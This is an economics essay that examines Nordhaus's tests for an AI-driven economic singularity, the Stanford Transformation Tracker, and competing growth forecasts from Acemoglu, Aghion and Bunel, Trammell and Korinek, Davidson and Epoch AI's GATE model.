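Nordhaus treats the two columns as alternatives and calls the result ambiguous. But his singularity model assumes that capital improves 10% a year and labour does not improve, so only the last column is consistent with it. All three estimates in that column are below 1, so on his own assumptions the test leans towards a negative result. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates for 1948–2014 and 1965–2014 do not differ significantly from 1 once he corrects for errors that persist from year to year.

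He also estimated σ for information capital alone by comparing changes in its price with changes in its share of the capital stock. For information-processing equipment, σ is 1.57 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 since 2000. For software, it is 1.25 since 2000. These numbers are weaker evidence for a singularity than they appear, because they measure how readily firms buy computers instead of other machines and buildings, while the model depends on how readily computers replace labour. The method also attributes every change in share to the change in price, so it breaks down when relative prices hardly move, as with research and development between 1989 and 2000, where it gives a σ of 387.

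Nordhaus calls the result of the second, simpler test decidedly negative. He adds that a positive result would not have proved much, since productivity can accelerate for many reasons.

### Extending capital's share in a straight line

In 2015 capital received about 40% of income in US business outside farming. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches 80%. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the rise takes 85 years, until 2100, which is the date Nordhaus gives in his text. In his summary table he rounds the 85 years up to 100.

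The date depends heavily on which years are used for the projection. At the slower rate since 1990, 0.2 points a year, the same 40 points would take 200 years. At the average rate since 1950 in Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share would not reach 80% for nearly 400 years. Nordhaus's margin of 20 years either way is much too narrow. He also warns that part of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors, neither of which is related to computers.

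A straight line is a tolerable guide to the acceleration if the economy is already on the explosive path and nothing else changes, though its predictions are late. On the path calculated in the previous section, with σ at 1.25, capital's share rises by 0.58 percentage points in the first year and reaches 80% in about year 56. A line drawn at the first year's pace reaches 80% in year 81, about 25 years late. A line drawn in year 20 reaches it in year 62, about six years late.

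Nordhaus found that capital's share has risen by 0.47 points a year since 2000, close to the 0.58 points a year at the start of the explosive path. Capital's share alone therefore cannot distinguish the recent United States from the opening years of a singularity. The clearer difference is in the growth rate, which rises by three points in the first 20 years of the explosive path but did not rise comparably in the United States after 2000.

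The 80% threshold is also late, because in the same calculation growth has already doubled when capital's share reaches 52%. Rising from 40% at 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach 52% in about 25 years.

Nordhaus's extrapolation fails badly if the pace of automation changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, a drop of nearly four points a year, which is eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus extended. GDP then grows 15% a year while capital's share is only 55%. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows that growth could become extraordinary long before capital's share came near 80%.

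Nordhaus's fifth test shares this weakness and has another. He extrapolates information capital's share of the capital stock at its 1960 to 2012 growth rate to estimate when it will reach 80%. But the 80% in his simulation is capital's share of income. Nothing in the model implies that growth passes 20% a year when computers and software make up 80% of all capital.

### Progress that the statistics miss

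Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has argued that Silicon Valley's products are raising productivity in ways that official figures do not capture. Nordhaus answers with a test that doesn't rely on measuring those products correctly. If statisticians underestimated how fast computers improve, and airlines used computers to fill more seats, the airlines' output would rise faster than their measured inputs, and the missing progress would appear as airline productivity. Hidden progress in computing should therefore speed up measured productivity growth in industries that use computers.

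Nordhaus looked for one in detailed industry data for 1987–2014 and found none. Computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year. The industries that accelerated most included heavy users of information technology, such as data processing, and light users, such as fishing.

This test covers only what firms buy. Consumers bought 23% of US information goods and services in 2002, worth about 2.5% of GDP, and errors in measuring these purchases don't pass through other industries. Nordhaus calculates that if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by as much as 10% a year, they would understate total growth by 0.025% a year, which "hardly makes a dent". The correct figure is ten times larger, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, a quarter of the TFP growth he reports for 2000–14. He treats 10% as an upper bound, so the true error is probably smaller,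 but he dismissed it too quickly. Even an error of 0.25% a year would not turn the slowdown into an acceleration on the scale of his simulation.

The same argument has returned with AI. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reports the view of the Nobel laureate Michael Spence that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. The Business Times' *虚实之间*, a Chinese translation of the same article, gives two of his examples. A computer that costs 1,500 Singapore dollars today is far better than one sold for the same price 20 years ago, and doctors who use AI may give better care and have more time for golf. The first example is weak for the United States, where the capital data Nordhaus used already correct for quality. The second is stronger. Nordhaus says his test works best where output is easy to measure, as in steel and corn, and less well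 in finance and health care. AI's early gains may be concentrated in those services.

### From draft to published article

According to the technology news site Futurism, an earlier version of the paper had seven indicators, two of them positive. One was an accelerating fall in the prices of capital goods. The 2017 draft has six, and the version published in 2021 kept them, judging by the list that Stanford researchers took from it.

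The published version is more cautious than the 2017 draft. The draft's abstract says the tests suggest that the singularity is not near. The introduction to the 2021 article, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give "early warning signs". In the draft, Nordhaus had hoped to keep a running scoreboard.

The evidence behind Nordhaus's published conclusion is older than the article's date suggests and predates any economic use of large language models. The introduction describes the US economy as of 2019, and the files in Nordhaus's data and code (2021) include capital-stock data last changed in 2014 and industry data last changed in 2019.

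### How early the warning would come

The main objection to all these tests is that the data move only once the change is under way. Productivity statistics measure what firms have already done, so they would have looked the same in 2015 whether AI was going to transform the economy in three decades or never. Nordhaus answers that the shift in shares should come first, and that the loss of labour's share would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare.

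His simulation supports the second half of that answer. On the explosive path, capital's share rises 14 points in 20 years, more than its whole range in the United States between 1948 and 2015, so economists would notice. Growth does not pass 20% until about year 50, which leaves about 30 years of warning. But growth speeds up over the same 20 years, so the shares do not move first, and the faster growth would be at least as conspicuous.

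Income shares do give an earlier signal than growth if information capital starts small. If it earns 4% of income, its effective quantity grows 20% a year and σ is 1.25, then after 20 years it earns about 8.5%, while its contribution to growth has risen only from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. Ordinary swings in productivity growth between decades could hide that rise in growth, but the doubling of the share would be hard to miss. This is the best case for Nordhaus's approach, and the evidence so far points against a singularity, since computers' share of private business income has fallen since the late 1990s.

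Stable income shares are good evidence against the process Nordhaus modelled, but poor evidence against a rapid change in models where automation drives growth. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over about half of all tasks after 1950 with little effect on capital's share, because better machines lowered it while further automation raised it. The automated share of tasks could rise from the 81% they estimate to 99% with similarly little effect on income shares, and the economy could then change quickly when machines took over the last tasks.

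### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has turned Nordhaus's list into a monthly Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 series for signs of explosive growth. The tracker is part of a set of AI indicators launched on 10 June 2026. The team includes Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, and Philip Trammell. The 1 July 2026 version shows no decisive evidence of transformation.

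The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the test of σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital–output ratio because its expected direction is unclear in theory. It also drops productivity growth that the official accounts leave out because nobody publishes regular figures for it, though the team plans to add some from GDP-B, a lab project that tries to value what GDP misses.

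The new indicators are output growth, labour productivity growth, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. The last is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose a device sells for $100. The firm that assembles it pays $20 in wages, earns $20 on its capital and buys $60 of parts, and the parts makers pay $15 in wages and earn $45 on their capital. Capital's network-adjusted share is then 65%, although capital receives only half of what the assembler itself pays to workers and owners. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour anywhere in the chain, and output could grow in proportion to capital, as in the models where machines make all goods.

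| Indicator | Rating, July 2026 | What the series does |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
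| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild evidence | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild evidence | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild evidence | Rising since the pandemic |
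| Growth in electricity generation | Mild evidence | Slightly above its average |
| Capital's share of income | Strong evidence | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong evidence | Still on its long upward trend |

To rate each series, the team fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and allows for fluctuations that last several periods. It then simulates many paths that the series might have followed after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and compares the actual average over the past year with those paths. A value above 95% of them counts as strong evidence, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and one in the lowest 20% as contradictory evidence. Everything else is neutral. Because a share cannot go above 100%, the team converts shares to the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower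 limit.

Flattening the trend in 2010 affects the results more than anything else in the method. Suppose capital's share has risen by a steady 0.2 points a year since 1997. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level. If ordinary fluctuations rarely exceed 2.5 points, the series is rated strong evidence, although its pace has not changed in three decades. The team does this on purpose, because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. A strong rating therefore doesn't imply an acceleration, and both series with that rating are continuing old upward trends.

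If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance, and the same number contradictory. The tracker has six mild or strong ratings and no contradictory ones. That is more than chance would usually produce, though the indicators overlap and the old trends explain part of the excess. The newer movements, in computing equipment, software and electricity, are rated mild and are inputs to AI rather than results of it. As Nordhaus found in 2017, capital's share and information capital are rising, but productivity growth is not.

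An earlier version of the page, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab published as Takeoff Tracker, rated real interest rates as neutral. The July version rates them as mild evidence, with the same comment. No other rating changed, which suggests that the series is close to the boundary between the two categories.

### Two signs that point the other way

The Stanford team expects that in an economic explosion the capital–output ratio will eventually fall and real interest rates will rise. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus instead says that capital will rise ever faster relative to output, and that returns on capital and real interest rates will fall to zero.

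His own equations can decide between them. In the long run of his model Y = c × A × K, so the ratio K/Y is 1/(c × A), which falls as fast as A, the productivity of capital, grows. The return on capital before wear is c × A, which rises at the same rate. The explosive path from the previous section behaves this way from the start:

| Year | Capital at cost, relative to output | Yearly rise in effective capital relative to output | Return on capital after wear |
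|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.7% | 6% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 8.3% | 16% |
| 40 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 38% |
| 60 | 0.8 | 5.7% | 104% |

Both sides are partly right about the capital–output ratio, because they measure capital differently. Nordhaus specifies efficiency units, which count a computer that is twice as fast as two computers. Measured this way, capital grows faster than output, by about 8% a year in the early decades. But the gap between their growth rates shrinks from the start, and the ratio eventually levels off at 1/c. His test is therefore right to look for a rising ratio but should not require the rise to accelerate. When capital is valued at what it cost to build, the ratio falls, as the Stanford team says.

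Nordhaus's data are corrected for quality, so his negative result is still some evidence. In the early decades of his simulation, the ratio of capital to output rises several per cent a year, whereas the US ratio fell slowly between 1960 and the end of his data. However, most American capital is buildings and ordinary machinery, so fast progress in a small information sector could easily be hidden in the total. He found that the information components of capital had risen only modestly relative to output.

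Nordhaus's draft is wrong about interest rates. He introduces the claim with John Maynard Keynes's idea of the "euthanasia of the rentier", in which capital becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing. Nordhaus notes that Keynes's outcome occurs when σ is below 1, and that capital's share goes to 100% instead when σ is above 1, but he does not make the same correction for the return on capital. The error may come from the fall in income from a given amount of computing power, which reaches 93% by year 40 in the table. But a dollar then buys more than 50 times as much computing power as at the start, so it earns almost four times as much before wear.

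The mistake does not affect his six tests, because none of them uses interest rates. But it means he left out one of the few indicators that could move before the economy does.

### What interest rates could reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that financial markets can help to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, because long-term interest rates depend on what lenders and borrowers expect, while wages and productivity describe the present. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates to attract their savings. Real rates also rise if people expect AI to cause human extinction, because savings are worth less to someone who may not live to spend them.

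Suppose, following a standard rule of thumb, that people ask for one point of interest for each point of expected growth, plus one point because they prefer to consume sooner. Expected growth of 2% a year then implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% implies 11%. An annual extinction risk of 2% adds about two more points. If investors were confident that a growth explosion was near, the rise in interest rates would be unmistakable.

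The July rating of mild evidence falls well short of that. The evidence also has other possible explanations, such as heavy government borrowing. A ten-year rate reflects only the next ten years, so an explosion that investors expected in 15 years would hardly affect it.

Uncertainty weakens the signal further. Suppose income has a 4% chance each year of jumping by 30%. Average growth rises by 1.2 percentage points, but with typical risk aversion the safe interest rate rises by only about 0.6 points, because savers know the jump will not come in most years and value an asset that pays the same either way. The rest of the effect appears as a higher expected return on shares.

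### What investment could reveal

Companies' investment also reflects their expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts and analysts' estimates put it at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. As a share of all US private investment in buildings, equipment and intellectual property, it rises from 3.3% in 2022 to about 14% in 2026. These ratios are approximate because the companies' spending is worldwide, but they show how quickly a share that Nordhaus extended over a century can change. The capital stock changes much more slowly than yearly spending, which helps explain why the Stanford team gives information equipment only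 a mild rating.

Wachter and Wachter then ask how much more productive the AI industry would have to become to justify this spending. In their model, a profit-seeking firm wants capital in proportion to its productivity. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, they find that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold. Investment rises sevenfold between 2022 and 2027 because firms that want 2.7 times as much capital have to invest far above their normal rate while they catch up.

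One such jump would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for another jump of the same size in each of two years, with a 50% chance each time. Their abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 extra points of GDP by 2030, but their introduction puts the highest case, which they call the singularity, at about 40. Even 58 points would amount to about 12% a year, below the 20% Nordhaus uses to date a singularity. They assumed the 50% chance to produce scenarios in line with industry forecasts, so the investment data support the first jump much better than the later ones.

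Their model also shows how weak a signal interest rates may be. Expected long-run growth in the model is about 7% a year, but with substantial risk. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the expected extra return on shares rises by three points. On these assumptions, investors could expect very fast growth on average even if the real interest rate were only slightly above its usual range. Chow and colleagues' test is more informative about a future that investors regard as nearly certain.

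The investment test's weak point is its assumption that companies spend only what they expect to earn back. In the interview with Khanna, Spence calls the AI boom "a little" of a bubble and says companies will invest too much rather than fall behind. If fear of rivals drives part of the spending, the estimated 2.7-fold rise in productivity is too high. This can be checked, because in the model, output in the AI sector should eventually rise by the same factor as its productivity. If the five companies' AI revenue grows much less than that after the data centres open, they will have built more than the technology could justify.

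## What forecasters built on the theory

Nordhaus looked for an acceleration in past data, while forecasters have put numbers into the growth models. Those who started from the same task models have reached very different conclusions. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Coefficient Giving in 2021, asks whether the world economy could grow 30% a year before 2100.

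### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's estimate uses a result that economists call Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten. When a technology makes a small part of the economy's work cheaper,

TFP gain = share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy spends 5% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 15%. The saving frees labour and machines worth 0.75% of GDP to make other things, so TFP rises by 0.75%. The computer industry's small contribution to total growth, explained earlier, follows from the same arithmetic.

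The formula leaves out later adjustments, such as firms buying more bookkeeping because it is cheaper. In a competitive economy, this causes little error if the change is small. Firms have already moved workers and machines to the point where the last one adds the same value in every use, so moving a few more gains almost nothing. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, therefore hardly matters for small changes, although it largely determines the results in the models of a singularity.

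The table compares the theorem with an exact calculation in a task model. The first two rows use the inputs of the forecasts described below.

| What AI does | Theorem | Exact, σ = 0.3 | Exact, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the cost of 4.6% of GDP by 15.4% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| Cuts the cost of 30% of GDP by 22.8% | +6.8% | +7.6% | +8.3% |
| Cuts the cost of 50% of GDP by 90% | +45% | +108% | +272% |

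In the last row the theorem is badly wrong, and σ matters a great deal. The exact gains are larger than in Jones and Tonetti's one-off calculations because here the workers and machines that AI frees move to other tasks instead of standing idle.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, begins with a task model like the one he built with Restrepo and uses Hulten's theorem to turn it into a forecast. He splits each half of the formula in two. The share of GDP that AI affects is the share of work exposed to AI multiplied by the fraction of that work where using AI pays. The cost saving is the saving in labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace where his inputs come from:

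- *Exposure, 19.9% of GDP.* This comes from a study of language models, which counts a task as exposed if AI can greatly reduce the time it takes, whether AI replaces the worker or helps.
- *Profitable use, 23% of exposed tasks.* The source is a study of computer vision, which estimated how often American firms would save money by adopting it at current costs.
- *Labour saving, 27%.* This is the average of a 40% gain for professionals who used ChatGPT for writing and a 14% gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant.
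- *Labour's share of the cost, 57%.* This is adjusted for the kinds of work that AI affects.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6% of GDP, and multiplying the last two gives a saving of 15.4%, so TFP rises by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the first draft's upper limit of 0.71%. Acemoglu later lowered it to 0.66%, which the same formula gives if labour's share of the cost is about 53% instead of 57%. GDP would eventually rise more than TFP, by about 1%, as savers built extra capital.

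Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early studies tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and where success is easy to recognise, such as solving a customer's problem. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective measure of success from which a system could learn.

The second input is the weakest. It describes one technology at one date, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not become any cheaper to use. That is hard to defend given how much the cost of computing fell over the previous 70 years. The labour savings also come from tools that existed before 2024.

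### Aghion and Bunel's reply

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and change three of the four inputs. Aghion also co-wrote the 2019 chapter on automated research, so he too helped build the theory he applies.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Fraction of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
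| Saving in labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% (no change) |
| All four together | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

A gain of 6.8% over ten years is 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Several inputs account for the difference, and exposure contributes most. The 60% comes from a study of which human abilities AI can match, whereas Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a study of individual tasks. The 60% is also a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

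The 50% figure is better supported. The computer-vision study also projected what share of exposed tasks would be worth automating if costs kept falling. If costs fell 22% a year, which matches one estimate of the recent decline in computing costs, about half would be worth automating within ten years. If they fell 50% a year, about 80% would be.

The 40% figure includes a study that Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow, in which programmers gained 55.8%. Aghion and Bunel also use a later figure for customer-service staff, whose gain settled at about 25%. Both forecasts treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in labour costs, which can overstate the saving. If a worker produces 40% more an hour, each unit takes only 29% less labour. Using 29% lowers Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to 0.49 points a year.

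With the lowest value for every input, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the same as Acemoglu's estimate. With the highest values, they get 1.24 points. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the result of the inputs they find most plausible, and the range is not a probability interval.

Aghion and Bunel's second method estimates AI's effect from earlier technologies instead of a task model. When European factories adopted electricity, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year to 3.1%. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. AI would raise annual growth by 1.3 percentage points if it matched electricity, or by 0.8 if it matched computers. Electricity took about 30 years to have this effect, because factories had to replace the central shaft that drove every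 machine with a separate motor for each one. Aghion and Bunel date the machine-learning approach to AI from the 1990s, so a similar delay would end about now.

The two methods' results are closer than they look, because the historical figures are for labour productivity and the task formula gives TFP. With capital's share at one third, 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth eventually add about one point to labour productivity growth, the middle of the historical range. This agreement supports using the larger inputs in the task formula only if AI resembles electricity and computers, and choosing those two technologies for comparison already assumes that AI will succeed.

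In both methods the boost ends once firms throughout the economy have adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel think that AI's effect on research could raise growth permanently, but they do not include it in either estimate because they see no reliable way to measure it. They give the example of materials science, where AI has suggested millions of new materials that someone still has to make and test. They also see a risk that the few large companies that dominate the supply of data and computing power could keep out the new firms that would turn AI into growth.

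### What the formula leaves out

Every input in Acemoglu's formula is a fraction, so its result has a ceiling. If AI were useful and cost-effective in every task and eliminated all labour costs, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. No choice of inputs can produce growth of 20% or 30% a year. The theorem measures a single saving, whereas in the task models an economy that needs no labour can grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

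The formula also excludes research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu dismisses this channel in one sentence, although it could be the most important. The critique argues that using more computing and other capital in research could double productivity growth. Doubling the 2000–14 rate would add one percentage point a year, about 14 times Acemoglu's estimate for all of AI.

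Whether that doubling could last depends on φ, the returns to existing ideas. In the earlier calculations, automating half of all research tasks doubled the long-run growth of ideas when φ was 0 and σ was 1, but when φ was −2, even full automation fell well short of doubling it. The critique is therefore right that the omission could be large, but a temporary surge is easier to justify than a permanent doubling.

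Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why forecasters neglect research. Economists understand production better, and earlier automation mostly affected less skilled work. The second reason may no longer hold. They cite a study that ranked "scientists and researchers" first among 11 groups of jobs for exposure to language models.

The formula also leaves out new tasks. If AI creates new work for people, as earlier technologies did, the gains could be larger than Acemoglu's figure, and workers could receive a larger share of them.

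### From the equation to 20% growth

The other line of forecasting starts from models of what happens when machines can do everything. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed these models in a 2020 working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and have revised the survey several times, most recently in September 2025. They ask which assumptions would make Kaldor's facts stop holding, but not how likely any scenario is. They mainly find that the facts stop holding under almost any standard assumptions if goods production is fully automated, but may still hold if only research is automated.

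One of their results leads directly from the theory of 2017 to a growth rate. Aghion and colleagues opened their chapter with Zeira's model, in which TFP growth of g and a capital share of α give long-run growth of g/(1−α) per worker, or 1.5% a year when g is 1% and α is one third. Trammell and Korinek keep the equation but change what the remaining share stands for. Once machines do all the work, the only input that saving cannot increase is natural resources, which they lump together as land. Land receives about 5% of income, so capital's share rises to 95%, and

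long-run growth = 1%/(1−0.95) = 20% a year

This is more than 13 times as fast as before, and is also the growth rate Nordhaus uses to date the singularity. Ideas still grow at 1% a year. Growth is higher only because nearly all inputs to production can now accumulate, so extra output becomes extra inputs with little loss.

But the formula gives no date, and the economy may take a very long time to approach 20%. Trammell and Korinek describe the productivity of a fully automated economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The table shows how much this number matters. As in earlier examples, it assumes that people save 24% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year and TFP grows 1%.

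| Yearly output per unit of capital when full automation begins | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, as in the earlier examples | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 42% | 34% | 28% |

All four economies end up at 20%, but the first would take well over a century to reach even 15%. A forecast of explosive growth within a few decades must therefore assume both full automation and machines that produce far more, relative to their cost, than today's capital does. A cheap robot able to do any job might well meet the second condition, but no one has observed an economy with such robots. The same difficulty arose with B in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

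Another case in the survey shows that labour's share of income from consumer goods can stay constant during rapid growth, and so give no warning of it. Suppose machines can build machines without workers, but consumer goods still need labour in fixed Cobb-Douglas proportions. If the stock of machines grows 30% a year and capital's share in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows 10% a year while labour's share of income from those goods stays at two thirds. Trammell and Korinek consider this an exception, because any other σ in consumer goods changes the result. But it explains why Trammell's team at Stanford looks at the whole supply chain of electronics. The survey finds little sign of such a process so far in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

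### Davidson's 30%

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as ten times the rate of the past century, or about 30% a year. The world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years.

Davidson starts from the history of growth over thousands of years. He builds on a 2020 study by his colleague David Roodman, which Trammell and Korinek cite for the view that population growth over the past million years was roughly hyperbolic, that is, it followed the simplest equation of a Type II explosion. The path that equation gives depends on φ. A positive φ fits the long record better, but a value close to zero fits the record since 1900 better, so the forecast depends on which period describes the future.

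To choose between them, the report for Coefficient Giving turns to growth theory and the old loop between population and output. The end of that loop explains why growth has been steady in the richest countries for 150 years, and AI that can replace workers would restart the loop. The historical acceleration of growth is then evidence about this mechanism as well as a curve to extend.

The models also show how fast machine productivity would have to rise to meet the deadline. Suppose machines took over all goods production in 2026 and each unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year. Assume also that saving and depreciation rates stayed the same and land imposed no limit. For growth to reach 30% by 2100, the productivity of machines would have to rise about 2% a year, twice the growth rate of US TFP in 2000–14. If full automation came only in 2050, the required rate would be 3%. Reaching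 Davidson's threshold by 2100 would therefore take either much more productive machines at the outset or faster progress in ideas, which automated research could supply. Research affects the timing of the explosion more than whether it happens.

It could also give a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek note that US spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of GDP, so there is ample room to increase it. If that spending rose fivefold and research effort rose with it, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 70% larger, even if φ were −2.

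### GATE

In the forecasts so far, someone chooses how much work AI can do and the model calculates the result. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the automated share as well. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and GATE is a simulation that links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. Its three parts form a loop:

- *AI development.* Spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If spending doubles, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms need a third as much of it, effective compute rises 8.4-fold.
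- *Automation.* More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More effective compute for running the systems adds digital workers to the tasks that AI can already do. This is the same distinction as Tadepalli's between capability and efficiency.
- *The economy.* Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and part of the output pays for more AI.

The model takes weak links from the theory of 2015–20, letting users set how strongly tasks complement each other. It also takes from that theory research that improves hardware and software with diminishing returns. It adds the costs of expanding capital quickly, which the older models mostly ignored. A planner chooses how much to invest in order to maximise the value of future consumption. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing full automation requires, which would normally reduce investment.

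GATE's users must also choose what happens to displaced workers, and the choice can reverse the effect of automation. In the economy with 100 workers, 200 machines and σ at 0.5, raising the automated share from 50% to 60% increased output from 267 to 294, because the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If they leave the labour force instead, output falls to 263, because the machines are spread over more tasks and the tasks left to people get no extra labour. GATE models only these two extremes, perfect movement and no movement.

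Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out new tasks and all productivity growth that does not come from AI. Leaving out new tasks makes full automation look closer than it may be, because the list of tasks that AI has to learn never gets longer. Trammell and Korinek similarly criticise forecasts that extend today's pace of automation to a fixed list of jobs. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new tasks, which probably makes the gains from AI look smaller. Leaving out other productivity growth makes growth look smaller in GATE, because the model includes a new drug or a better engine only in the form of automation.

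GATE's scenarios depend on the settings the user chooses, so it has no single forecast. Trammell and Korinek group it with models that calibrate the feedback between AI and its own development. These models predict that AI could automate nearly all research within several years and that rapid growth would follow, though Trammell and Korinek describe some elements of the models as speculative.

The survey also gives its own estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. People learn from far fewer examples than machines do, perhaps about 10,000 times fewer. If the amount of data that machines need halves every year, that gap closes in about 13 years. But Trammell and Korinek take the yearly halving from a review that they cite elsewhere for a fall in the computing power that AI needs. A system can need less computing power without learning from fewer examples, which weakens the estimate.

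### Where the forecasts part

| Forecast | σ | Share of work that machines take over | Ideas | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hardly matters | AI affects 4.6% of GDP | Left out | 10 years | +0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Hardly matters | AI affects 30% of GDP | Discussed but not counted | 10 years | +0.68 points a year (0.07 to 1.24) |
| Trammell and Korinek, full automation with land | Machines fully replace workers | 100% | Grow at today's rate | Long run | About 20% a year with TFP growth of 1% |
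| Davidson | Machines can replace workers | Enough to make labour accumulate | Grow faster as the economy grows | By 2100 | Tests for 30% a year |
| Epoch AI | Set by the user | Rises with computing power, up to 100% | AI hardware and software only | Set by the user | Depends on the settings |

Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from the share of work that machines eventually take over. Aghion and Bunel's inputs raise Acemoglu's estimate nearly tenfold, but it stays below one percentage point a year. Adding the capital that savers would build brings it to about one point. If φ is −2 and the population grows 1% a year, automating all research while people still make the goods adds less than 0.2 points to long-run growth. Automating all goods production raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20%, even if ideas grow no faster than now.

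In the same test run in reverse, if people keep just 5% of tasks and σ is 0.3, long-run growth falls from 20% to 0.5% a year, the rate in Jones and Tonetti's example.

Acemoglu's and Davidson's forecasts differ partly because Acemoglu asks what AI will add in ten years, while Davidson asks what could happen over eight decades. Growth could be almost unaffected until 2034 and still reach 30% by 2090. Acemoglu's forecast does conflict with those in which AI automates nearly all research within several years, because they would contradict it within the ten years it covers.

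Evidence on AI's effect on today's jobs mainly helps test the small forecasts. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study finding that language models had so far raised productivity only modestly. That result fits Acemoglu's inputs better than Aghion and Bunel's. But it is little evidence of what share of tasks will eventually be automated, since a system that does 95% of the steps in many jobs could still need a person in nearly all of those jobs. Better evidence would come from tasks that machines have taken over completely, especially tasks involved in making machines.

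### An assumption in AI safety

AI safety researchers have also used the theory. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm from AI as capable as the most skilled people. They say that research on economic growth models makes it plausible that AI systems will automate research and enter a "runaway positive feedback loop", in which the research produces more AI systems and more efficient ones, and these do still more research.

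This is the model of automated research without the rest of the economy, so it does not depend on automated factories, wages or income shares. The estimates for research in general, with φ near −2, do not support a runaway loop on their own. The case for one depends on AI research, where the return to research may be above 1. The loop can produce more efficient systems through software alone, but producing more systems requires chips, power and buildings, which take time to build.

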